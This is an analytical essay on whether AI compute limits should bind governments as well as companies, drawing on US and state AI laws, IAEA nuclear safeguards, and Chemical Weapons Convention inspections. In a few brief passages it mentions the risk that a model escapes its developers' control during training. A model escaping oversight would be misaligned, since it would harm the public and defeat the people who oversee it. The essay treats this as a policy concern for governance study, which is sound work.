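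Executive Order 14110 put its reporting duty on "companies". It called for a separate memorandum on the government's own "AI used as a component of a national security system", a legal category that covers intelligence, military command and weapons. Biden signed that memorandum in October 2024. Its rules mostly governed how agencies used AI, such as keeping a human in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it did not extend the 10^26-operation reporting duty to agencies.

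California law defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Courts don't usually read a general word like "person" to include the government. A government laboratory would also be unlikely to count as a large developer, because it has no gross revenue in the ordinary sense. New York and Illinois use nearly the same thresholds.

All three state laws also narrow the risks that developers must consider. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control. They exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", a phrase that the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* shares with California's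 law. A company that sells to the Pentagon still has to report, but it doesn't have to assess the danger that the armed forces will lawfully use its model to kill people. None of the laws assigns anyone to decide what is lawful.

California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency can therefore override parts of the law by signing a contract with conflicting terms.

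### Why California cannot inspect a federal laboratory

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. The Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819 that states may not tax the federal government's operations, and it has also barred states from regulating them unless Congress clearly consents. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Court ruled that Kentucky couldn't make army bases obtain state air-pollution permits, even though Congress had told federal sites to meet state pollution standards. Congress then amended the Clean Air Act to require the permits, and it could likewise require federal agencies to comply with state AI-reporting laws.

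Federal contractors have less protection from state law than federal agencies do. A state can apply an ordinary law to a company that works for the federal government, provided the law doesn't treat federal work worse than other work. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation, because it applied only to them. However, in *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Court treated a federally owned plant as shielded from direct state regulation even when a private company ran it, unless Congress had clearly allowed such regulation. Many national laboratories are also federally owned and privately run, including Lawrence Livermore in California, which designs nuclear weapons and is managed by a private consortium for the Energy Department.

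Congress, unlike the states, can give orders to federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act nevertheless repeats the states' exclusion for lawful federal activity almost word for word. It also defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would not naturally describe a weapons laboratory.

### One run, three owners

Suppose someone in California trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one. This would take about 58 days on 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Who has to report the training run depends on who trains the model and for whom.

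| | Company, for customers | Contractor, for a defence ministry | Government laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, had it survived | Reports before and during training | Reports, since the duty fell on companies | No duty |
| EU AI Act | Notifies, if it offers the model in the EU | No duty if the work is exclusively military | No duty if exclusively military; a civilian body would notify if it put the model on the EU market |
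| California SB 53 | Reports at release | Reports, unless its federal contract conflicts | Out of reach |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, once in force | Reports at release, with audits in Illinois | Reports, but ignores risks from lawful federal use | Out of reach |

The contractor's position in California is the least certain. Handing the finished model to the Pentagon counts as deploying it, unless the main purpose is evaluation, so the contractor would have to publish a report. It could redact whatever was necessary for national security. A secrecy clause in its contract would probably remove the duty to publish, though a court would have to decide what counts as a strict conflict between the contract and the law. If the contractor lost control of the model and someone died, it would have to report the incident whoever the customer was, but the secrecy clause might remove that duty too.

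A company can also appear in the table twice, for example if it sells one model to the public and fine-tunes a copy for the armed forces. It would have to send California a report on the public model, but would have to report on the military copy only if the changes were substantial and the contract allowed the report.

### Whether a government should have to report

The EU says it excluded military and national security AI from the Act because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble adds that public international law is a better framework for military AI. The EU therefore can't supervise the French army, but France could still impose the same reporting duty on itself. International law mainly covers what an army does with a weapon, and it does little to address the risk that a model escapes its developers during training, which can happen in a government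 laboratory as easily as in a company.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a public list of military training runs, with dates and sizes, would show a rival where a state was putting its effort. But reports can be kept confidential. California already keeps summaries of internal-use risks out of its public records and restricts them to staff who need to see them. A defence ministry could report to a few legislators with security clearance. This would do little for a treaty, because rival governments would learn nothing from the reports, but the executive would have to tell someone outside it about its training runs, which it does not have to do now.

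Legislators also have a good reason to start with companies, which do most of the frontier work. Bernabei and colleagues cite a count in which industry led 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning advances of 2022. Industry's lead is a weaker reason to exempt governments, especially when a ministry can pay one of those companies to do the training.

Defenders of the exclusions can argue that democratic governments already answer to legislatures, inspectors general and courts. Amodei relies partly on such checks in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants models above a compute threshold to be independently tested, and he wants the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. To restrain governments themselves, he would subject autonomous weapons to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Those checks apply when a government uses a system, which may be long after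 it trained that system.

The existing overseers also have limits. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can investigate secret programmes, but the Secretary of Defense can halt an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national-security grounds if Congress is told. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Courts have to wait for someone to sue, and people who can't show that a secret programme affected them usually have no case. Congress has the most power, since it controls funding and its intelligence committees see classified work. Its members can't ask about a training run unless they already know about it, but Congress could add a clause to the annual defence bill requiring notice of any government run above 10^26 FLOP.

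### Whether FLOP is the right thing to count

Gupta and Reddie think that compute is a poor guide to danger. Executive Order 14110 was written out of concern about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but its reporting rule depends on the size of training runs. Such a rule misses dangerous small systems and covers large ones that are not dangerous. One of their examples is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Training such a model takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by what a system can do or what its owner intends, and would keep testing systems against updated benchmarks.

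The usual argument for a compute threshold is that developers know their compute budget before they train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that they often find out what the model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone, because few companies can afford such large training runs. Belfield treats the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and he accepts that the case for it would weaken if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

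Belfield's answer seems good enough for laws about companies. SB 53 uses compute only to identify which developers it covers, then defines the harm by deaths and financial damage. This partly answers Gupta and Reddie's complaint that officials never settled what they wanted to prevent. Their objection is much stronger for military AI, because a law like this would not cover an army's small targeting models even if it applied to the army in full.

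Replacing the FLOP threshold with a judgement about danger would make the rule harder for outsiders to check. With the right records, an outsider can check a FLOP count for a government's run as well as a company's, but would find it much harder to dispute an intelligence agency's opinion of what a model can do. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency, which itself uses frontier models, leads the process of deciding which models qualify for review. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute broadly welcomed the order but was concerned about how vague that process was, according to 560 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

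## Nuclear safeguards and the exemption of the nuclear-weapon states

An outsider can at least check a FLOP count, and international inspectors have checked stocks of uranium and plutonium for decades. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna body linked to the United Nations, which tracks these materials so that countries can't secretly turn them into bombs. Advocates of a treaty on AI compute often cite the agency as a model. But its inspectors spend nearly all their time in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty behind these inspections, and they accepted much lighter duties than they asked of everyone else.

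### The bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's checks on their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

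In return, as BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* explains, these members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament. The IAEA checks that they keep their side of the bargain, but no inspector checks the promise on disarmament.

### From eight kilograms to an inspection schedule

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. As NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes, a country measures the nuclear material it receives, produces, ships and loses, and declares its holdings to the agency, whose inspectors then verify the declaration. For each part of a plant they work out:

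material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer should be close to zero, but measurement error means it is rarely exactly zero. To decide how much error matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The agency also sets a deadline for noticing a loss, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon. The deadline is one month for highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran. It is also one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

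These deadlines determine how often inspectors visit. Under the standard schedule, they visit a store with more than 8 kg of separated plutonium every month and a spent-fuel pond every three months, and they check a low-enriched fuel factory's full inventory once a year. The agency can relax the schedule in countries where it is satisfied that nothing is hidden.

The 8 kg figure also determines how much inspectors check on each visit. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief needs four cans. If inspectors want at most a probability β of missing the theft, and the thief must empty d of the N cans, they need to open about

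n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

A 90% chance of catching the theft requires checking 175 cans. Seals and cameras reduce this work, because a can probably still holds what it held last month if its seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual.

Bookkeeping works less well at plants where plutonium flows through pipes. If a plant separates 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the annual error can reach 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A monthly balance could still be off by nearly 7 kg, so inspectors there rely heavily on cameras and continuously running instruments.

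In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also ran nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. By July 2026 safeguards covered 192 states (Madden, *Viewpoint*, 2026).

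### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

Iraq had joined the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been, but Iraq was secretly working on enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. The inspectors then uncovered a large programme that used electromagnets to enrich uranium, a method the Americans had used in the 1940s and then abandoned.

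The accounts had balanced because they left out the secret work. The agency already had the right to request special inspections, but had never used it to look for undeclared sites. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their basic safeguards agreement. Countries that accept it also declare their uranium mines, fuel-related research and manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit other buildings at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and take swabs, which can pick up particles that reveal undeclared enrichment.

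Even with these powers, ruling out secret nuclear work is slow. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that the agency has reached its "broader conclusion", which covers undeclared as well as declared material, for 75 states. The agency is still evaluating another 63 states that have both agreements in force.

An exiled opposition group, rather than inspectors, first publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The IAEA then investigated and found violations. It can't impose sanctions itself, but it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed them.

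In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian facilities that were under safeguards. The attacks gave Iran an obvious reason not to reveal where its remaining material is. Iran later wrote that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026). The agency aims to detect missing highly enriched uranium within a month, but for 2025 it couldn't verify Iran's declared stock at all, according to the EU's statement. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) records that Britain, France, Germany and the United States introduced another resolution in June 2026.

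### What the United States offers

The NPT doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. All five have made "voluntary offers", but these differ from other members' comprehensive agreements on nearly every point that matters for a symmetric limit.

| | Non-nuclear-weapon state | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The state, for all nuclear material in peaceful use | The state, for material at sites it lists and the IAEA selects |
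| Who inspects? | The IAEA | The IAEA |
| What may it withhold? | Commercial and other secrets, under agreed restrictions | Anything of "direct national security significance" |
| What follows a breach? | The board can report it to the Security Council | The same on paper, but the United States has a veto there |

Comprehensive agreements also have a military gap, because a country may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor if it first makes arrangements with the agency. No country has yet done so, though the EU's statement mentions continuing consultations with states that plan nuclear-powered vessels.

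The American agreement came into force in 1980. According to its preamble, the United States made the offer to reassure other countries that inspections wouldn't put them at a commercial disadvantage. Their companies would otherwise have faced intrusions that American competitors escaped. The agreement therefore puts American and foreign industry on a more equal footing, but it doesn't restrict what the US government does with nuclear material. Washington can add or remove sites as it sees fit. It must normally give advance notice before removing a site that the agency has selected, except in exceptional circumstances.

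All civil nuclear facilities licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) go on the list of sites the IAEA may select for safeguards, unless the government has designated them as having direct national security significance, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. The list has close to 300 entries. According to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA has selected only about 20 since 1980, and by the end of 2020 it was inspecting one, a storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina. Three fuel factories and an enrichment plant were submitting accounts of their nuclear material but were not being inspected.

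The agency has good reason to choose so few facilities. Its budget is limited, and confirming that a fuel factory in Washington State has lost no uranium would reveal very little about a country with thousands of warheads.

The State Department normally receives advance notice of inspections, and an NRC employee accompanies the inspectors at licensed sites. The government can shield anything it considers sensitive, but the operator must then make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data another way.

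The United States also has an Additional Protocol, with the same national security exclusion. According to NRC's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008), it adds declarations about mines, research, manufacturing and trade, and short-notice access to all buildings at selected sites. Inspectors may take environmental samples only where the government specifically authorises it. Congress's findings in *22 USC 8101* call American participation "completely voluntary" and rule out inspections of, or declarations about, anything of direct national security significance, which would include an Iraqi-style secret building.

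The other weapon states offer little more. In 2019 the five together had eleven facilities that were under safeguards or held safeguarded material, according to a list that Hiroshima for Peace took from the IAEA's annual report. China, France and Britain had three each, and Russia and the United States had one each. In 2024 the IAEA worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide. Its yearly conclusion for the weapon states covers only material in "selected facilities" and allows for material that a government has properly withdrawn from safeguards.

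This is tolerable in the nuclear case because nobody uses the voluntary offers to check whether the United States has nuclear weapons. But if a compute cap held governments to the same limit as companies, a list that omitted their military data centres would leave out the sites most worth inspecting.

### Article VI after the 2026 review conference

Article VI commits all NPT members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline or target for reductions. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them, but its advisory opinions aren't binding.

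Members review the treaty every five years or so, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on it and Iran rejected it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded sites.

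Even a deal on Iran would not have settled the argument over Article VI. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states had already forced the removal of language calling on them to start disarmament negotiations, along with milder requests for transparency. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. US officials argue that a two-country deal no longer fits the strategic situation, and China's build-up supports their argument to some extent. BASIC complains that demands for restraint are now one-sided. The next review conference is in 2031.

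Yet the unequal treaty has lasted more than half a century, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Members without nuclear weapons gain some assurance that their neighbours aren't building them either. Countries with no frontier AI developers might accept an unequal compute treaty for a similar reason. China seems to have little reason to accept one unless it were in the upper tier.

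### An IAEA or an NPT for AI

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and several AI companies and academics discussed an "IAEA for AI". Belfield has since proposed one of the more detailed versions, an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of national testing institutes and summits, begin with remote monitoring and send inspectors into data centres only later. The inspectors would visit the largest clusters and perhaps test randomly chosen racks for tampering, to learn as little as possible about trade secrets.

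A second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the agency's standards. Belfield compares it to the NPT, whose Article III makes exports of nuclear material conditional on safeguards. Under the agreement, countries could import large quantities of the best AI chips only if the agency had found that they complied with its standards. He thinks the threat of losing access would be effective because chips go out of date quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. The agreement would need active support only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

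On paper this improves on the NPT, whose 1967 cut-off is permanent. A country's standing would depend on its current behaviour, and a country that lost access could regain it. Belfield acknowledges that critics may see an unfair divide between countries allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. He replies that export controls already deny China the best chips, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. He nevertheless expects the agency to start with US allies and without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage.

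Cutting off chip supplies as a penalty would again divide countries into two tiers. A country that imports chips could lose access to them, but the United States designs most of them and leads the group that would decide who gets them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American supplies, though both depend on the United States for their defence. Belfield also proposes that Washington and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, so the main enforcers would also be the main developers.

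The plan also starts by harmonising national rules for companies. The EU and American rules exempt most military work, so an agency that only harmonised them would keep that exemption. To bind governments, its founding agreement would have to cover military clusters explicitly. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, which suggests that such an agreement would be hard to negotiate.

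### Chips compared with plutonium

Belfield's analogy is strongest on supply. He cites between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of dual-use nuclear equipment under export controls, while many steps in chipmaking have only one to three companies. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in a pipe because they come in whole units, and manufacturers could give each one a unique identity that inspectors check against a register.

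The safeguards arithmetic applies quite well to chips. Since 1,000 H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed ceiling in about a month, that number would be a "significant quantity" if inspectors came monthly. With yearly inspections it would be only about 80, because a smaller cluster would have longer to reach the ceiling. Suppose a company declares 5 million chips, about Google's holding in H100-equivalents, and 1,000 are missing. By the formula used for the plutonium cans, inspectors who checked about 11,500 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Belfield's hope that random audits would be enough looks reasonable for declared chips. But such audits would not find the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably moved already, the same problem that safeguards had in Iraq.

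The analogy is much weaker for detecting how chips are used. A civil power reactor typically runs on uranium enriched to about 5%, so a stock enriched to 90% is suspicious anywhere, and inspectors can find traces with a swab even after the equipment is gone. A chip used last month for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. A government could violate the limit without moving the chip or breaking a seal, so inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were computing, from records, network traffic or power use.

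Another difference is that nuclear material, unlike a trained AI model, can't be copied, so inspectors can sometimes verify that a country has given up its weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and let the IAEA check its accounts of the enriched uranium. A government that had trained a forbidden model could hand over every chip it used and still keep a copy of the weights on a few hard drives.

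## The Chemical Weapons Convention and inspection of both governments and companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every member to give up the same weapons, unlike the NPT, which gives nuclear-weapon states a privileged status. The same inspectors visit army depots and commercial chemical plants. This makes the convention the closest precedent for a compute limit that treats governments and companies alike. The convention has 193 member states, according to Wasil and colleagues. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed.

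### What the ban covers

Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, so the ban depends on purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* repeats the treaty's permitted purposes, which include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, riot control and military uses that don't depend on toxicity. An army may therefore use a poisonous rocket fuel or keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but it may not put nerve agent in a shell.

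Inspectors can't see a purpose, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses that could also go into weapons, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics. A plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of one in a year must declare it, and above 200 tonnes it can expect inspectors.

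The convention uses quantity thresholds, like those in AI laws, to determine who must report, and the kind of intent test Gupta and Reddie favour to determine what is illegal. A government therefore can't escape the ban by staying under a reporting threshold.

### Declarations, inspections and national law

Members declare their weapons, weapons factories and relevant chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), OPCW inspectors regularly visit declared military and industrial sites to check the declarations, and a network of approved laboratories analyses samples.

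The eight countries that declared chemical weapons stockpiles have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes, according to NACWC, India's authority for the convention. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Both it and Russia had missed their original deadlines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At the time of the Center's account, Russia was little more than halfway through, and inspectors had carried out over 2,600 inspections at weapons sites and 1,800 at industrial sites, in 86 countries.

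The treaty binds only states. Each member must therefore pass a law applying the ban to its own people and companies, as Tucker explained in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* in 2001. The American law, quoted in a Department of Justice brief, makes it a crime for a person to make, own or use a chemical weapon. It exempts federal agencies only for weapons they are holding until they can destroy them. This exemption is far narrower than the exclusions in AI reporting laws.

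### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover only sites that a country has declared. If one member suspects another of hiding something, it can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. According to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a critical review of the convention's first two years, the idea came from a US draft treaty that Vice-President George Bush took to Geneva in 1984. The draft allowed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal.

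*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the final procedure. The requesting country identifies the site, draws a perimeter around it and gives the reasons for its suspicion. The OPCW's Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive, which requires a three-quarters majority. No citizen of the requesting or inspected country may serve on the inspection team, but the requesting country can send an observer who stays in contact with its embassy.

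| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW tells the country which site the team will visit | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |
| The country starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| The country accepts the perimeter or proposes a wider one | 24 hours after arrival |
| The team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| The team gets inside | 108 hours after arrival |
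| The team finishes | 84 hours after getting inside, unless the country agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to base |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

If the inspectors and the country can't agree on a perimeter within 72 hours, the country's wider one becomes final. At an undeclared site, five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. The wait is much shorter at most declared sites, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and start work within three hours of arriving.

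The country cannot turn inspectors away, but it can restrict what they see once inside, under rules called managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. If it withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that the item is unrelated to the suspicion, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may use these measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

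### Why nobody has requested one

In nearly thirty years, no member has requested a challenge inspection. Tucker was puzzled that the United States had not requested one in Iran, which American officials had publicly accused of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. He suggested that Washington might not want to reveal its intelligence, or might fear that Iran would demand an inspection in the United States in return. A compute limit that allowed every member to be inspected on the same terms would raise the second concern too, giving each a reason not to request the first inspection.

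Members also have gentler options. Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* lists consultation, clarification and investigations of alleged use. China, Russia, India, Iran and others argued around 2001 that a country must exhaust consultations before requesting a challenge inspection. Tucker replied that the two are alternatives under the treaty.

He thought an inspection would probably not find conclusive proof of a violation, but that the possibility could still deter cheats. He also warned that the longer members left the procedure unused, the more political and difficult the first request would become. Nineteen years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called the procedure "uncharted territory". It examined a 2018 gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma that killed about 43 people.

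### How Washington gave itself a right to refuse

In 1984, the United States proposed inspections that nobody could refuse. Its 1998 implementing act, in U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, nevertheless allows the president to deny "a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. Smithson discusses this as a power to refuse challenge inspections, but the wording isn't limited to them, and "any facility" includes private plants. The section doesn't provide for review of the president's decision, and its only restraint is an opening phrase about consistency with the goal of eliminating chemical weapons.

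Companies have no such power. If an owner withholds consent, the government can ask a judge for a warrant, and the same act makes it unlawful to obstruct an authorised inspection. For a challenge inspection, the judge must find probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. This test is stricter than the treaty's, which requires the accusing country to state a "concern" and provide the information behind it, and that country might have to show its intelligence to an American court.

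The act contains two other exemptions. One forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The OPCW has approved American laboratories, which could still analyse the samples, but Smithson doubts that other governments would trust their results. The other exemption concerns mixtures that contain Schedule 3 chemicals. Governments and industry had informally agreed that plants should declare mixtures with a concentration above 30%, but Congress raised the threshold to 80%.

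Clinton administration officials defended the refusal power as standard language that would protect the country from frivolous requests and that no president would use. Smithson answers that the Executive Council can already block frivolous requests, and that other countries could copy even an unused exemption. A better defence is that, according to Tucker, the administration accepted the exemptions in a deal with Senate leaders to get the treaty ratified. Without them, the United States might have stayed outside the convention. No president is known to have used the power. Doing so would be lawful in the United States but would breach the treaty, which permits no reservations to its articles.

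Other countries copied the American exemptions, as Smithson said. India's 2000 act lets its government refuse inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or "economic interests". This clause covers fewer sites than the American one but adds economic interests as a ground for refusal. A later chapter of the same act, NACWC's *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, also bans sending samples abroad. Tucker reports that Russia, too, had begun to copy the exemptions. When American officials limited the number of munitions that inspectors could tag and sample, Russia and South Korea repeated their reasons almost word for word.

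The United States was three years late in declaring its chemical industry, so inspectors couldn't visit American plants and went mostly to European ones. In 1999 European governments refused to accept any more inspections until the United States complied. It filed the declaration in May 2000, though it had also needed that time to settle which agency was in charge.

American companies did not cause these problems. The chemical industry had helped design the inspections and, according to Smithson, never asked for the exemptions. Tucker says that inspected firms were generally willing to compromise with the OPCW over access while US officials "refused to budge". Yet by then the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons and never use them again. It would presumably resist inspection of military data centres much more strongly, because it wants to keep them.

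### Syria, Russia and the limits of the inspectors

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026).

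The OPCW could collect evidence of these attacks, and from 2018 its members also let it name the attacker. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several of them. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes responses to breaches ranging from informal clarification to sanctions and referral to the Security Council. Russia, Assad's ally, has a veto on the Council. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, but this did not remove any of Syria's weapons.

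Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into suspicious sites. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). The OPCW had reported gaps in Syria's declaration for years but could not find what was missing. Syria's ambassador to the organisation told Arms Control Today that even now he doesn't expect a completely accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

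In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the organisation did not say who had made it. In 2020 it also confirmed that the blood of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had contained a poison of the Novichok family. The OPCW's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules, but none asked to inspect a Russian laboratory.

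Governments also control the OPCW's council and budget. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the council is examining allegations that Sudan's army used chemical weapons, and that Sudan will keep its seat on the council until May 2027. Sudan says it is willing to cooperate. Koblentz reports that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons. In 2001, the OPCW risked having to cut its industry inspections from 140 a year to 25 because of unpaid bills. A large contributor can therefore weaken inspections by withholding money, without leaving the treaty or refusing inspectors entry.

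### The same equality without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also binds all its members equally, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a research organisation that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Smithson notes that few governments besides the United States disputed this. Defectors exposed the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

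Diplomats then spent more than six years drafting a protocol that included declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of the government's own research into defences against germ weapons. Wasil and colleagues mention only the commercial secrets, but the government also had secrets to protect. That September the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, work the agencies considered defensive.

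The concern about catching cheats was serious because a laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample and clean its equipment before a visit, whereas a chemical arsenal fills whole depots. AI training is similar in scale to a chemical weapons programme, but it leaves little evidence afterwards, as a biological weapons programme does.

### A data centre with two kinds of customer

Suppose a company has 100 halls with 1,000 H100 chips in each, and rents some of them to a defence ministry. Under a rule modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, all the chips would have to be declared, whoever was using them. Inspectors would also need access to both commercial and military sites, because the ministry could otherwise evade the limits by using whichever sites were exempt. The Soviet Union hid biological weapons work in a similar way, through a nominally civilian organisation called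 Biopreparat.

Inspecting randomly chosen halls would protect some secrets and still catch large violations. One hall could exceed Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a month. If inspectors may enter 20 of the 100 halls, they have only a 20% chance of picking that hall. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same month would need ten halls, and the chance of picking at least one of those is about 90%. The inspectors must choose the halls themselves, because if the ministry may put even one off limits, it could hide the smaller run there.

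Other parts of managed access would work badly at a data centre. Logging off the computers protects unrelated secrets at a chemical plant, but at a data centre it would hide most of the evidence. Inspectors at the gate may not search staff or their personal cars, so someone could carry a model's weights out. Five days' notice is far too long, because an operator can stop a training run and give the chips other work within minutes, while nerve agent can leave traces that a laboratory will find weeks later. The inspectors would need a record, which the operator couldn't alter, of what the chips had been doing before the notice came.

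The convention's restriction on sample analysis is more promising. A laboratory that reports only whether a listed chemical is present reveals little about a factory's other products. If both sides trusted the equipment, a test that showed only whether a data hall had exceeded its permitted FLOP would keep the ministry's work private.

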